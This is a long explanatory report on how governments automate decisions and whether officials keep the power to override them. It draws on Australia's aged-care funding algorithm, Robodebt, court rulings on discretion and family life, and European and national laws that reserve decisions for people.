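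According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), Anderson called the tool a "technological black box" because the public couldn't see how answers became results. A year earlier, a departmental official had written that it was not a black box because outside experts could examine it, but they could have done so only if the department had given them the equations. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, less than three weeks before the report, and Anderson said it wasn't yet clear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce a result.

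Anderson also criticised how the department had described its preparations. The department cited the trial of 22,000 people and the 200,000 later assessments, which it had used to revise the algorithm, but Anderson replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* adds that he found no meaningful consultation on the current model, and that the department hadn't checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

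The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically right or how often they were wrong. Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* describes a complaint in the report from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological disease and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. The case is worrying, but it does not show how many others there are.

The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. He also wanted an independent review of the system, better explanations of how to challenge a decision and stronger audits. The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to its narrower escalation route. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 and has promised an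 independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year.

In November a Senate committee went further and called for changing the law immediately to allow overrides at the point of assessment. The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, had already introduced a bill that would do this and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm had got their case wrong. A campaigner's petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, states that the Senate has passed the bill and that the government is blocking it.

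### Robodebt and disability budgets

Anderson also found that the department hadn't complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, Australia's 2015 to 2019 scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. One called for people affected by automated decisions to have plain explanations, a way to seek review and access to the rules. The other called for a body to monitor and audit such decisions.

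Robodebt took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those for which they had truthfully reported no income. The system then raised a debt, and the person had to disprove it. The government eventually admitted that averaging alone gave it no lawful basis for such debts. The aged care tool differs in this respect because the Rules prescribe the algorithm's result.

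Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* compares Robodebt and aged care with plans for the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians. The scheme is moving towards software that generates a person's budget after an assessment of their needs. Critics call this "robo-planning".

### Is there a good case for removing overrides?

The department's main argument is that two people with the same needs should get the same money, and they may not if one has a generous assessor and the other a strict one. Such differences can be large among American asylum judges and Texan bail magistrates, and there is no obvious reason why Australian assessors would not differ too.

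But the algorithm makes only the last step consistent. The same assessor who might have been generous with an override also decides whether to record that a man needs "some" help with washing or a lot. If two assessors record his needs differently, the algorithm can give him two different funding levels. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports, in an exasperated tone, that when newspapers covered complaints about bad results in 2026, the department said assessors had entered the wrong information. If that is true, funding still varies with the assessor.

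Removing the override may hide the problem. An assessor who thinks level 3 is too low but can't override it has a reason to exaggerate the answers until the system returns level 4. Auditors can count and question overrides that have written reasons, but an exaggerated answer looks like any other. It also corrupts the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

Cost is a more serious argument. Moving a package up one level adds A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. If assessors raised one in ten of the 390,000 packages by a level, at A$10,000 each, it would cost A$390 million a year. Assessors meet the people they help and don't have to fund the packages, so they would probably err on the generous side. ICE's supervisors erred the other way and detained more people than their tool recommended, but they worked for an agency that wanted detentions.

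Centre Alliance MP Rebekha Sharkie told parliament that the government had spent A$1.4 billion less than planned in the last financial year, so money wasn't the immediate obstacle. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the underspending was due to providers being unable to expand fast enough, but Sharkie cited an industry estimate that they could have served another 30,000 people. If Rae is right, giving one person more hours may mean giving someone else fewer, whatever the budget.

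Even if overrides cost a lot, a ban is a crude way to save money. The department could fund fewer overrides, require a second signature, or lower the amounts for every level and defend the cut publicly. A ban saves money only on people whose assessors would have said they needed more than the algorithm gave them.

The Ombudsman's finding about unchecked qualifications gives the department a better argument than any of these, though it also reflects badly on the department. Letting someone depart from the algorithm on clinical grounds is useful only if that person is a clinician, and the department hadn't made sure of that.

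## What the law obliges officials to consider

Australia's aged care department could take away its assessors' overrides because its lawyers read the Aged Care Rules as leaving assessors nothing to decide. Where the law does leave officials a choice, courts require them to take relevant matters into account and not to settle the result before hearing the case. In countries that protect family life as a human right, officials must also keep any interference with it proportionate. Judges developed most of this law when officials worked from paper files and now have to apply it to decisions made with software.

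### Matters that officials may not ignore

In Britain and other common-law countries, a court can set aside a decision if the official ignored something the law required them to consider. A statute may name these matters, or a court may infer them from the statute's purpose. The law also bars officials from considering some matters, such as an applicant's politics, and lets them choose whether to consider many others.

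Under this duty, the father whose deaf daughter relies on his signing would first have to show that her needs are something officers *must* consider. If so, a court could set aside a decision based on a form with no field for her needs, particularly if the school's letter was in the file. Officials also can't always defend a decision by saying they lacked relevant information. In a 1976 case about schools in Tameside, near Manchester, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, expected a minister to take reasonable steps to obtain it.

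Officials who must consider a matter can usually decide how much it should count. In a 1995 planning case involving the supermarket chain Tesco, Lord Hoffmann said that an authority could give a relevant consideration whatever weight it thought fit, or none, as long as it didn't act irrationally.

American courts impose a similar duty on federal agencies that make or change policy. *DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. When the first Trump administration decided to end it in 2017, many recipients had started degrees or businesses, bought homes and had children. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Department of Homeland Security had acted unlawfully, partly because it hadn't considered whether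 people had reasonably relied on the programme and how much that mattered. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the department might decide that other interests outweighed theirs, but held that it had to weigh them before ending the programme.

The same duty could in principle apply to a new version of a scoring tool. But people can't rely on points they don't know about, so no father could have made plans based on getting three points off for his son. An agency can also satisfy *Regents* with one good memo about everybody affected, without considering any individual family.

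### A policy and somebody to listen

The classic case on officials binding their discretion in advance, which lawyers call fettering, is the House of Lords' *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). A 1966 Act allowed the government to pay businesses at least 20 percent of the cost of new equipment. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders, so at least £800,000 was at stake. The cylinders cost about £20 each, but officials had a rule of paying nothing for items that cost less than £25.

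The company argued that officials with discretion couldn't adopt such a rule. Lord Reid disagreed. He said that an authority dealing with many similar applications will almost certainly develop a precise policy, and that this policy can even amount to a rule, provided the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The authority doesn't have to hold a hearing to do this.

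An agency that uses a points table can pass this test if an officer reads the school's letter and can change the result. It fails if the letter goes into a comments field that nobody opens, or if the software rejects any other result. CLIC's *Fetter of discretion*, a guide to Hong Kong law, explains that a blanket policy is objectionable because it fixes the outcome regardless of the facts and so closes the decision-maker's mind. The New York order in *Velesaca v. Decker* addressed a similar complaint about ICE.

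The test is not very demanding, because an officer who reads every letter and rejects them all may still pass. An override rate below one percent, like the one alleged in New York, is evidence, though not conclusive, that officers weren't listening. Perhaps very few people had anything new to say, though that seems unlikely among people with children, illnesses and decades of residence.

### Is the interference proportionate?

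Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and family life. A government may interfere with them only under a law, and only as far as necessary for aims such as public safety or economic well-being. British judges ask whether the aim is important enough, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less intrusive measure would be enough, and whether the result strikes a fair balance between the person and the community.

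A tool that offers only two options can get the question about less intrusive measures wrong even if it counts the harm to the family. In the earlier detention example, where a missed hearing counts as a loss of 100, the tool recommends detaining a father with a risk of 0.60, for a total loss of 45. Suppose weekly reporting would cut his risk to 0.20 and add a loss of 5. The total would then be 20 + 5, or 25, well below 45. A tool without this option can't recommend it, so officers would have to work out the alternatives themselves.

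It is harder to say whether a government can test a rule's proportionality once and then apply the rule to everyone. Britain tried something like this in 2012, when it set a minimum income for people who wanted to bring a foreign husband or wife to the country. The partner in Britain had to earn at least £18,600 a year, plus £3,800 for a first child from outside Europe and £2,400 for each further one (Knights, 2017, *R (MM (Lebanon)) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*). The rule ignored the incoming partner's likely earnings and any help from relatives.

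One of the people who challenged the rule, known as MM, earned too little to meet it, but his wife was a pharmacist with good prospects of skilled work, and relatives had promised support. The couple were unlikely to need benefits, and preventing benefit claims was one of the rule's main purposes. The Supreme Court accepted that the rule would cause significant hardship to many thousands of couples and their children, but upheld it in principle (The National Archives, 2017). A court can strike down such a rule under Article 8 only if, in all or nearly all cases, officials couldn't apply it proportionately, and here they could still grant visas outside the rules. The judges also thought it rational for the government to prefer rules that were simple to operate and easy to check.

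But the court rejected the government's original idea that courts should review the rules instead of each family's case. Article 8 can't fit into "a rigid template", so a tribunal has to consider special cases for itself. The rules could ignore a pharmacist's likely earnings, but officials would find it much harder to justify ignoring them when considering a case outside the rules. The court also declared the rules and the instructions to officers unlawful because they didn't properly reflect the separate statutory duty to consider children's welfare. Under the instructions, officers looked for needs that only the applicant's presence could meet, such as support during a major medical procedure.

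The government changed the rules that summer to implement the judgment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 20th July 2017* (2017). The income requirement remained and has since risen. Morris (2026), in *UK Spouse Visa New Rules 2026*, puts the usual figure at £29,000 in November 2026.

*MM (Lebanon)* makes it hard to challenge a decision algorithm as a whole in Britain. Courts would probably uphold one that treated a fifth of families disproportionately if officials could correct those cases. Those families would then depend on the exceptions procedure. In MM's time, visa officers abroad had to refer such cases to a unit in London. Families also have to know that exceptions exist. MM and his wife hadn't applied, apparently because they saw no point in paying for an application that was bound to fail.

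The European Court of Human Rights was stricter in *M.A. v. Denmark* (2021), where it found that Denmark had breached Article 8 by making some refugees wait three years for family reunion without assessing their cases individually. *Second Reading Briefing Immigration Asylum Bill* (2026), from ILPA, Britain's association of immigration lawyers, notes that Denmark then cut the wait to two years.

### Lists that judges and ministers have written

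The Strasbourg court also has a list of what to consider before a government deports somebody for a crime. It began with *Boultif v. Switzerland* (2001), about an Algerian man with a Swiss wife and a two-year sentence for robbery. The court named eight criteria:

- the nature and seriousness of the offence
- how long the person has lived in the country
- the time since the offence, and the person's conduct since then
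- the nationalities of everyone concerned
- the family situation, such as the length of a marriage
- whether the husband or wife knew about the offence when the relationship began
- whether there are children, and their ages
- how serious the difficulties would be for the husband or wife in the other country

Boultif won, largely because the court didn't think his wife could reasonably follow him to Algeria. In *Üner v. the Netherlands* (2006), the court made two more criteria explicit: the best interests and well-being of the children, and the solidity of the person's social, cultural and family ties with each country. Üner had come from Turkey at the age of 12 and had two small sons. He lost because he had committed manslaughter and the court thought his sons were young enough to adapt to life in Turkey. Their age counted against him, although a small child who stays behind may suffer most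 from losing a parent.

Canadian law lets officials exempt people from immigration rules on "humanitarian and compassionate" grounds. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican domestic worker with four Canadian-born children, asked for an exemption after overstaying her visa by more than a decade. An officer complained in notes on her case that she would be a strain on the welfare system. In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada set aside the refusal, partly because the notes gave an impression of bias. It held that officials must be "alert, alive and sensitive" to children's interests and give them substantial weight, though other reasons may outweigh them.

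*Kanthasamy* (2015) concerned a Tamil teenager from Sri Lanka who was living with relatives in Canada. Official guidelines described the hardship that could justify an exemption as "unusual and undeserved or disproportionate". The officer treated these adjectives as legal thresholds and tested each of the teenager's circumstances against them separately. The Supreme Court held that the officer should have weighed the circumstances together, and that the guidelines couldn't limit what an officer considers.

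Australia has gone further in ranking the factors. Its immigration minister issues binding directions to officials who decide whether a person with a criminal record loses their visa. Until 2023, ties to the Australian community were among the "other" considerations, which generally count for less than the "primary" ones. A direction that year made them primary, and Direction 110 kept them primary in 2024. The other primary considerations are protecting the community, family violence, the best interests of children in Australia and the community's expectations. Under Direction 110, protecting the community should generally outweigh the rest. When assessing ties, officials should give considerable weight to a person having grown up in Australia. If children's interests differ, officials should consider each child individually.

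### How the lists differ from a scoring table

| | What the author has ranked | What remains open | What the decision-maker must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg criteria | Nothing in advance | The weight of each factor in the case | How the factors balance |
| Canadian exemptions | Children's interests get substantial weight | Other facts, and the final balance | How the decision responds to the evidence, especially about children |
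| Australia's Direction 110 | Community safety, then other primary considerations, then the rest | How far to follow the general order | Why the relevant considerations lead to the result |
| ICE's tool from February 2015 | Every listed fact, in points | Only what a supervisor chooses to add | Nothing to the detainee about the score |

A scoring table would have avoided the officer's mistake in *Kanthasamy*, which was to assess each hardship separately. Suppose an exemption needs 8 points of hardship, and a teenager has 3 for trauma, 3 for discrimination in Sri Lanka and 3 for losing the relatives he lives with. An officer who compares each score with 8 would refuse him, but a table would add the scores to get 9, and he would qualify.

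But addition gives each fact the same value whatever the other facts are. Losing his relatives may matter much more to a traumatised boy than to a healthy one. Designers can handle this with an extra term:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₁₂x₁x₂

Here x₁ indicates trauma, x₂ indicates the loss of relatives, and w₁₂ is the number of points added only if both apply. The ten Strasbourg criteria would form 45 pairs even if each were a simple yes or no, and some facts matter only when three occur together. A model trained on past cases can estimate the effect of such combinations, but its estimates will reflect how officials treated them, including their mistakes.

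The legal lists are vague in a way that ICE's table, whatever its faults, is not. Two judges can honestly apply the same ten criteria and reach opposite results, and the person affected may not be able to tell which criterion decided the outcome. Direction 110 reduces this problem by ranking considerations, but the word "generally" lets officials depart from the ranking.

### Teachers sent across Italy

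Italian judges have considered what an agency must explain when software makes a decision. After a 2015 school reform, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to assign thousands of teachers to posts. Some were sent to provinces far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got posts closer to theirs, and the teachers said nobody could explain why.

In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers. It praised automation's speed and impartiality in handling large numbers of standard cases. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, which had to be reasonable and understandable to both people and judges. Since software has no discretion, the officials who design it must exercise theirs beforehand and provide a reasonable solution for every possible case, however unlikely, though Aristotle thought nobody could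 write such a rule.

The Council returned to the subject in December 2019 and found no reason in principle to keep algorithms out of discretionary decisions. It required, however, that a person be able to check a result and confirm or reject it, a safeguard it took partly from data protection law. It also held that companies supplying such software to the state accept the need for transparency and can't cite trade secrets to avoid it.

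An official description of the software may not be enough. *Weapons of Mass Deportation* (McCarroll, 2020) describes a New York forensic program whose code the city had kept from a defendant. When a court in a later case ordered the code's release, a defence expert found that the program's behaviour didn't match its published description.

These rulings gave the teachers a right to understand and challenge the rule, but the judges did not decide how much living near their children should count. A ministry could comply by publishing a clear algorithm that doesn't consider family, as long as a court found that reasonable.

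### Canadian visas and the officer's name

Canada's Federal Court has focused on the official's reasons. Visa officers there use Chinook, a spreadsheet-based program that displays many applications together and offers standard wording for refusals. The immigration department says Chinook doesn't make decisions. In *Haghshenas* (2023), an Iranian applicant for a work permit argued that the refusal was based on artificial intelligence. The judge accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but found that an officer had made the decision. He upheld it because it was reasonable on the record, regardless of whether anyone had used artificial intelligence.

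This approach has the advantage of simplicity, since the same standard applies to the reasons whoever drafted them. But a judge who looks only at the record can't see what was left off the spreadsheet on screen. Talbert raises this concern about disability claims. An officer who gives plausible reasons may also never have opened a letter that would have changed their mind.

Canadian officers must be satisfied that a visitor will leave, so refusals often cite the applicant's "family ties" in Canada and at home. Judges have set aside many refusals in which the officer didn't explain why these ties suggested that the person would overstay. In *Patel* (2020), the court accepted that officers have heavy caseloads and can keep their reasons short, but it still expected them to respond to the evidence. In these decisions, though, family matters only as a predictor of whether the visitor will leave,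 so a grandmother's wish to see a new baby may count as a reason to doubt that she will go home.

### Does a point count as considering a child?

If ticking "has a child" on a detention form takes a point off the score, and an officer signs the result, has the agency considered the child?

An authority whose software gives a relevant factor a single point may have done enough to consider it. In Lord Hoffmann's view, an authority can lawfully give a relevant matter no weight, so it is hard to see why one point is too few. American law offers more direct support. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the rules that Social Security examiners consult at the last step of a disability claim. The statute called for individual decisions, but the court held that the agency could settle general questions once, by regulation, instead of arguing about them at every hearing. The Italian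 judges similarly accepted that officials can exercise discretion when they design the software. A point also has a known effect, whereas an official who writes "I have considered the children's interests" may have thought about them only briefly.

The argument against automating these decisions is that considering something means thinking about it in the case at hand. In *Kanthasamy*, a Canadian court said that officials must define a child's interests and examine them with a great deal of attention, and that merely stating that they have taken those interests into account is not enough. In *Carrascalao* (2017), an Australian court set aside two visa cancellations because the minister had spent at most 43 minutes on both, although the papers ran to hundreds of pages. The High Court of Australia later said that officials must read, identify, understand and evaluate what the person says. Software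 can now help with much of the reading and identifying, so the disagreement is mainly about who evaluates what the person says.

Another Australian case, *Pintarich* (2018), raised the possibility that an automated result is not a decision. The tax office had sent a man a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt. Two of the three judges held that no decision had been made, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The third, Duncan Kerr, thought the law would have to adapt to automation. The majority's approach doesn't necessarily protect people, since here it let the tax office go back on its letter.

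*Heckler* suggests which questions a general rule can settle and which need individual assessment. The rules in that case settled how many jobs exist for people with given abilities, and the answer is the same for every claimant with those abilities. But how much a girl needs her father differs from child to child. A point value set after serious study of how detention affects children could reasonably settle the general part of that question, such as how much more harm it usually does to a child of three than to one of fifteen. Someone would still have to consider this girl's own situation wherever the law calls for an individual assessment.

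Even so, ICE did not consider a citizen child's interests by assigning points for the child, because those points served only as evidence in a forecast about the parent. The same would be true if an official had made the forecast without a computer.

### Where statute removes the duty

These duties depend largely on the legislation. If a statute requires a particular result when certain facts are present, officials have no discretion to fetter, and only those facts are relevant. Mandatory immigration detention in the United States works this way for the people it covers. US law also bars courts from reviewing officials' discretionary judgements about whether to detain or release a particular immigrant, but not from hearing constitutional challenges.

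Australia makes the decision in two steps. The minister must cancel the visa of anyone who is serving a full-time prison sentence and has been sentenced to at least 12 months, so officials cannot consider the person's children at that step. The person then has 28 days to ask for the visa back, and officials apply the list in Direction 110 only at that stage. Software could easily identify the people whose visas the minister must cancel. But officials will consider the children only if the prisoner, who may have poor English and no lawyer, sends a request in time.

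Britain's parliament has tried to control how much weight judges give to certain factors. A 2014 Act required them to have regard to several considerations, including that they should give "little weight" to a relationship formed with a partner while a person was in the country unlawfully. Rowe (2026), in *Requalifying Article 8*, argues that this had almost no restrictive effect. The Supreme Court held that the duty to "have regard" was flexible enough that judges never had to reach a result that breached the Convention. Judges continued to use the Strasbourg criteria.

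Other parts of the Act ended up strengthening families' rights. One protected an offender with a sentence of between one and four years from deportation if the effect on a child or partner would be "unduly harsh". In *KO (Nigeria)* (2018) the Supreme Court read this as a fixed threshold. Once the harm to the child reached it, the parent could stay, however strong the public interest in deportation. In this report's terms, the judges turned a weight into a constraint. Rowe objects that this can protect people who remain dangerous. Jonathan Collinson replies that the offender still has to prove the harm, so the right isn't absolute like the ban on torture.

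A new Immigration and Asylum Bill would reverse much of this. Rowe explains that it would bring back balancing for deportation and replace "little weight" with "no weight" for some family ties. Judges would no longer decide for themselves whether a child could reasonably be expected to leave the country with a parent who isn't facing deportation for a crime. Under the bill as introduced, expecting the child to leave would be unreasonable "if (and only if)" at least one of three conditions applied, such as the child getting no education in the destination country. ILPA objects that a judge couldn't consider anything outside the list, however compelling. This test would be much easier to automate than the present one.

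The bill would also restrict what counts as a family before any weighing begins. The Home Office's impact assessment, *Immigration and Asylum Bill IA* (2026), describes the aim as usually limiting family life to the "core cohabiting family unit". A parent who lives elsewhere would have to prove a genuine relationship with the child. UKNIP's *Government targets last-minute asylum claims and family life appeals* reports an amendment that would make courts examine how long and how often the two have been in contact. This is sensible, but counting visits would disadvantage a father whose former partner blocks them.

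Ministers say that people use Article 8 to avoid removal after serious crimes or illegal stays, and that the public interest should carry proper weight. ILPA replies that successful human rights challenges amount to only about 3 percent of completed deportations for crime. Other politicians have proposed more legal protection for family unity. The *Briefing for Due regard to family unity amendment* (2025) sets out a proposed duty on ministers, officers and tribunals to have due regard to keeping families together, and Parallel Parliament's *Border Security, Asylum and Immigration Bill Debate* (2025) records the case made for it in the House of Lords.

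The government's bill passed the Commons by 290 votes to 94 on 17 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s House of Commons passes controversial immigration Bill*. Ten days later, UK Parliament's *Immigration and Asylum Bill* (2026) listed it as before the Lords. Rowe expects the stricter weights to change little while the Human Rights Act remains in force, unless judges choose to rethink their approach. Another part of the bill, which would move appeals from tribunal judges to a new body of trained adjudicators, might prompt them to do so. Rowe doubts that a system staffed by non-lawyers can keep applying the full Strasbourg test, and suggests that courts might let the government's rules settle all but truly exceptional cases.

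## Laws that reserve some decisions for people

Courts can require officials to consider a child's interests, but that duty doesn't settle whether a program may make the decision. Other laws address this by reserving certain decisions for people, or by letting someone affected by an automated decision have a person review it. The father whose deaf daughter depends on his signing needs somebody to take her situation into account, but several of these laws require only that a person be involved.

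### Bans on automating discretion

Since January 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has set two conditions for issuing a decision entirely by machine (reproduced in LexMea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*). Legislation must permit it, and the authority must have neither discretion nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum*, which is leeway in applying a vague legal term. An examiner who decides whether a thesis is "satisfactory" has that kind of leeway.

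Most German states have adopted the same rule, according to *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (Guckelberger, 2024). The permission can come from a law on a particular subject, such as *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden* (Gesetze Bayern), which lets public broadcasters automate their licence fee notices, again only where they have no discretion. Tax and social security law are more permissive and let a computer decide a case unless something in it gives an official a reason to step in. Taxpayers can supply such a reason by writing in the free-text field of their tax return.

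Section 35a would stop a computer from deciding alone whether to detain the father, because release is a matter of discretion. But it restricts only *fully* automated decisions. If an official presses a button to approve the computer's proposal, the ban no longer applies, and section 35a does not require her to think about his daughter first.

Section 24 of the same act gets less attention but would help him more. It requires an agency that issues decisions automatically to take account of facts the person has supplied, if they matter in the individual case and the automated process wouldn't have found them. The agency must therefore consider the human factors a person raises in this way, but only where the law lets them affect the result.

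In Finland, an authority may decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires "case-specific consideration", or if an official has already assessed the parts that do, according to the English version of the Administrative Procedure Act in Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003). An official might decide whether a stepfather has been raising a child, and leave the software to calculate the family's benefit. The rules took effect on 1 May 2023, with an 18-month transition for systems already in use, according to Varma's *Automated decision-making*.

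Anyone who gets an automated decision can ask the authority for a free review, unless the decision gave them what they asked for. Software can't decide the review, except at Finnish Customs, which may grant a request for review automatically but must have an official issue any refusal.

This protects human factors better than section 35a does, because a person has to assess whatever needs assessing. That need is hard to recognise, because an authority writes its processing rules before it sees the case. Finnish Immigration Service's *Automated decision* lists applications for citizenship and for students' first residence permits among those it may decide automatically. A case that doesn't meet the conditions for automation goes to a person, as Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* explains for its own work. But if no rule mentions an applicant's unusual circumstance, the software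 will treat the case as an ordinary one.

### Rewriting discretion as a rule

An agency can try to get around a ban on automating discretion by removing the discretion. Suppose a statute says that it "may" waive a fee of €1,200 in cases of hardship. The agency adopts a guideline to waive the fee if a household's monthly income is below €1,800 plus €300 for each child. For a mother of two, the limit is

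€1,800 + 2 × €300 = €2,400

She earns €2,500 a month, so the program refuses. The program has no information about the €400 she spends each month on therapy for her disabled son, which leaves the family €2,100 to live on.

An official applying the statute could have counted the therapy. The guideline gives every case one correct answer, so the agency can argue that there is no discretion left to protect. In Germany this argument is weak if the guideline is only internal, because the statute still says "may" and officials generally have to stay willing to depart from their own policies. It is much stronger if parliament writes the formula into the statute. Section 35a then no longer forbids full automation, and the mother can lawfully be denied an official's judgement.

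Austrian law has required a person to approve every official decision, which rules out full automation, according to the government's notes to the reform (Österreichisches Parlament, *Erläuterungen*). The lower house voted to change this on 23 September 2026. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that under the new section 18a, discretion and vague legal terms don't in themselves prevent automation, for instance if the administration has laid down by decree how to use its discretion. The upper house still had to agree, but its approval looked like a formality.

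As safeguards, the new law requires an agency to test the system before using it, to be able to stop a case and pass it to a person, and to keep checking samples of the results. Except for automated fines, anyone who objects within two weeks cancels the automated decision without having to give a reason, and a person must make a new one. If the mother objected, somebody would therefore read her letter about the therapy. That might not help her, because the decree that the program followed may also bind the official.

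The Austrian government says it will automate only mass decisions, such as those on similar grant applications. State secretary Alexander Pröll told a parliamentary committee that the government did not have individual building permits in mind (APA-OTS, *KI in der Verwaltung*, 2026). But ministries, and in some cases the agencies themselves, will decide by regulation which kinds of decision to automate, so a later minister could choose more sensitive ones. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens objected to this in the debate (APA-OTS, *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren*, 2026).

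Bavaria has gone further with a law, passed by its parliament in 2026, that in principle lets AI make discretionary decisions in any administrative procedure, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports. Florian Herrmann, the minister who presented it, suggested starting with grants, public contracts, market licences and simple building permits. He pointed out that courts also overturn decisions made by people. Johannes Becher of the Greens wanted to keep people in charge of decisions that require experience and tact, and Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted a flood of lawsuits. Arnold may be right, because German authorities normally have to give reasons for a discretionary decision, and those reasons are hard to defend in court if nobody can show that they produced the result.

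The federal ban may not last either. A November 2026 draft from the interior ministry would let authorities fully automate decisions without a special law for each use, according to Presse Augsburg's *BMI plant Genehmigungsfiktion nach drei Monaten*. Under the draft, an official would still have to handle cases that warrant it, such as those that seriously affect fundamental rights, complex balancing decisions, and reasoned requests from applicants for a closer look. The cabinet expected to take up the bill in the second week of December (*Bürokratieabbau*), so section 35a still applies for now.

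The draft would weaken the ban, but it might protect some families better. Today an official can satisfy section 35a by approving a result without reading a mother's letter. Under the draft, a letter that gave reasons would itself be grounds for bringing in an official, if the agency had some way of noticing it.

### The right not to be decided on solely by machine

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards.

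Governments mostly rely on the exception for automation authorised by law. The authorising law must then provide the safeguards, so they can differ a lot between countries. Austria's two-week objection is meant to provide those safeguards. For decisions based on contracts or consent, Article 22 itself guarantees that people can get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

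A law that covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing leaves organizations room to try to avoid it by having a person sign off at the end. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score, and she wanted to know how the company had calculated the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

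The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Otherwise, neither company would have had to explain it, because SCHUFA could have said it made no decision and the lender couldn't have explained a calculation it had never seen.

The judges didn't say how much reliance is too much. The German court that referred the case had said a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, so the ruling leaves many cases of weaker reliance open. The judges also didn't have to consider a government agency that both calculates a score and acts on it. But later that month, Austria's highest administrative court applied the same reasoning to the employment service's model of job-seekers' prospects, and sent the dispute back for a closer examination of how much advisers relied on it.

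*SCHUFA* prevents an organisation from hiding an automated decision behind a person who always follows it, but it doesn't specify what else that person should consider. An agency could tell its officers to rely less on a flight score, and they could comply by studying a father's travel history without giving any more thought to his daughter.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally let software make significant decisions alone, as long as they inform people, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for decisions based even partly on sensitive data, such as health information.

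Article 22 and the new Austrian law also restrict automated decisions based on health data, which includes the daughter's deafness. A system that takes her deafness into account might not be allowed to decide by itself, whereas a system that uses only addresses and dates of entry would not face this restriction. An agency that wants full automation therefore has a reason not to ask about disability. The restriction makes sense when a diagnosis might count against somebody, but here the family wants the agency to know about the deafness.

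### What makes human involvement meaningful

Under British law, a decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision was based on profiling. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful, so a future government could lower the standard without a new act.

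Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, human oversight of an automated decision has to be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam took a similar approach in a case against Uber, which had deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found the company hadn't shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

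Many of the arrangements described earlier would do badly on this test. Australia's aged care assessors had no authority to change a funding level, and ICE's supervisors could decide without opening the facts behind a risk level. (Neither country is subject to the European rules.)

A low override rate isn't conclusive, so it would be more useful to know how long an official spent on each case, which documents she opened and what happened the last time she disagreed with the system.

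An official can be meaningfully involved in a decision without considering the family it affects. Suppose an officer spends an hour checking the father's address, his record and his chances of coming to court. She is competent, has the authority to release him and considers every fact that bears on flight or danger. Her involvement is plainly meaningful, but she may never learn that he has a daughter. The guidelines' phrase "all the relevant data" covers the daughter only if the law on detention makes her relevant.

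Germany is about to rely on this distinction in immigration cases. In July 2026 its cabinet approved a bill on the use of AI in asylum, visa and residence cases, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundeskabinett* (2026). Staff would still make the legal assessment and the final decision, and AI would only assist them. Pro Asyl, a refugee organisation, and the welfare association Arbeiterwohlfahrt warned that overworked staff might accept the software's suggestions uncritically. The bill's text, published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, also lists more uniform decisions as an aim. That could make outcomes depend less on which official handles a case, but it may also make officials less willing to depart from a suggestion because of a family's circumstances.

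### Oversight by level of risk

Newer rules require more human oversight where a system could do more harm:

| | Does it cover systems that only apply hand-written rules? | What it requires of people | Main ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No | The ability to understand, disregard and stop a high-risk system | Systems that don't materially influence a decision, unless they profile people |
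| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes | The final decision, at the two highest of four impact levels | A lower impact level |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | Oversight "suitable" for high-impact uses, and human review on appeal where appropriate | Waivers, pilots, or a finding that the use isn't high-impact |

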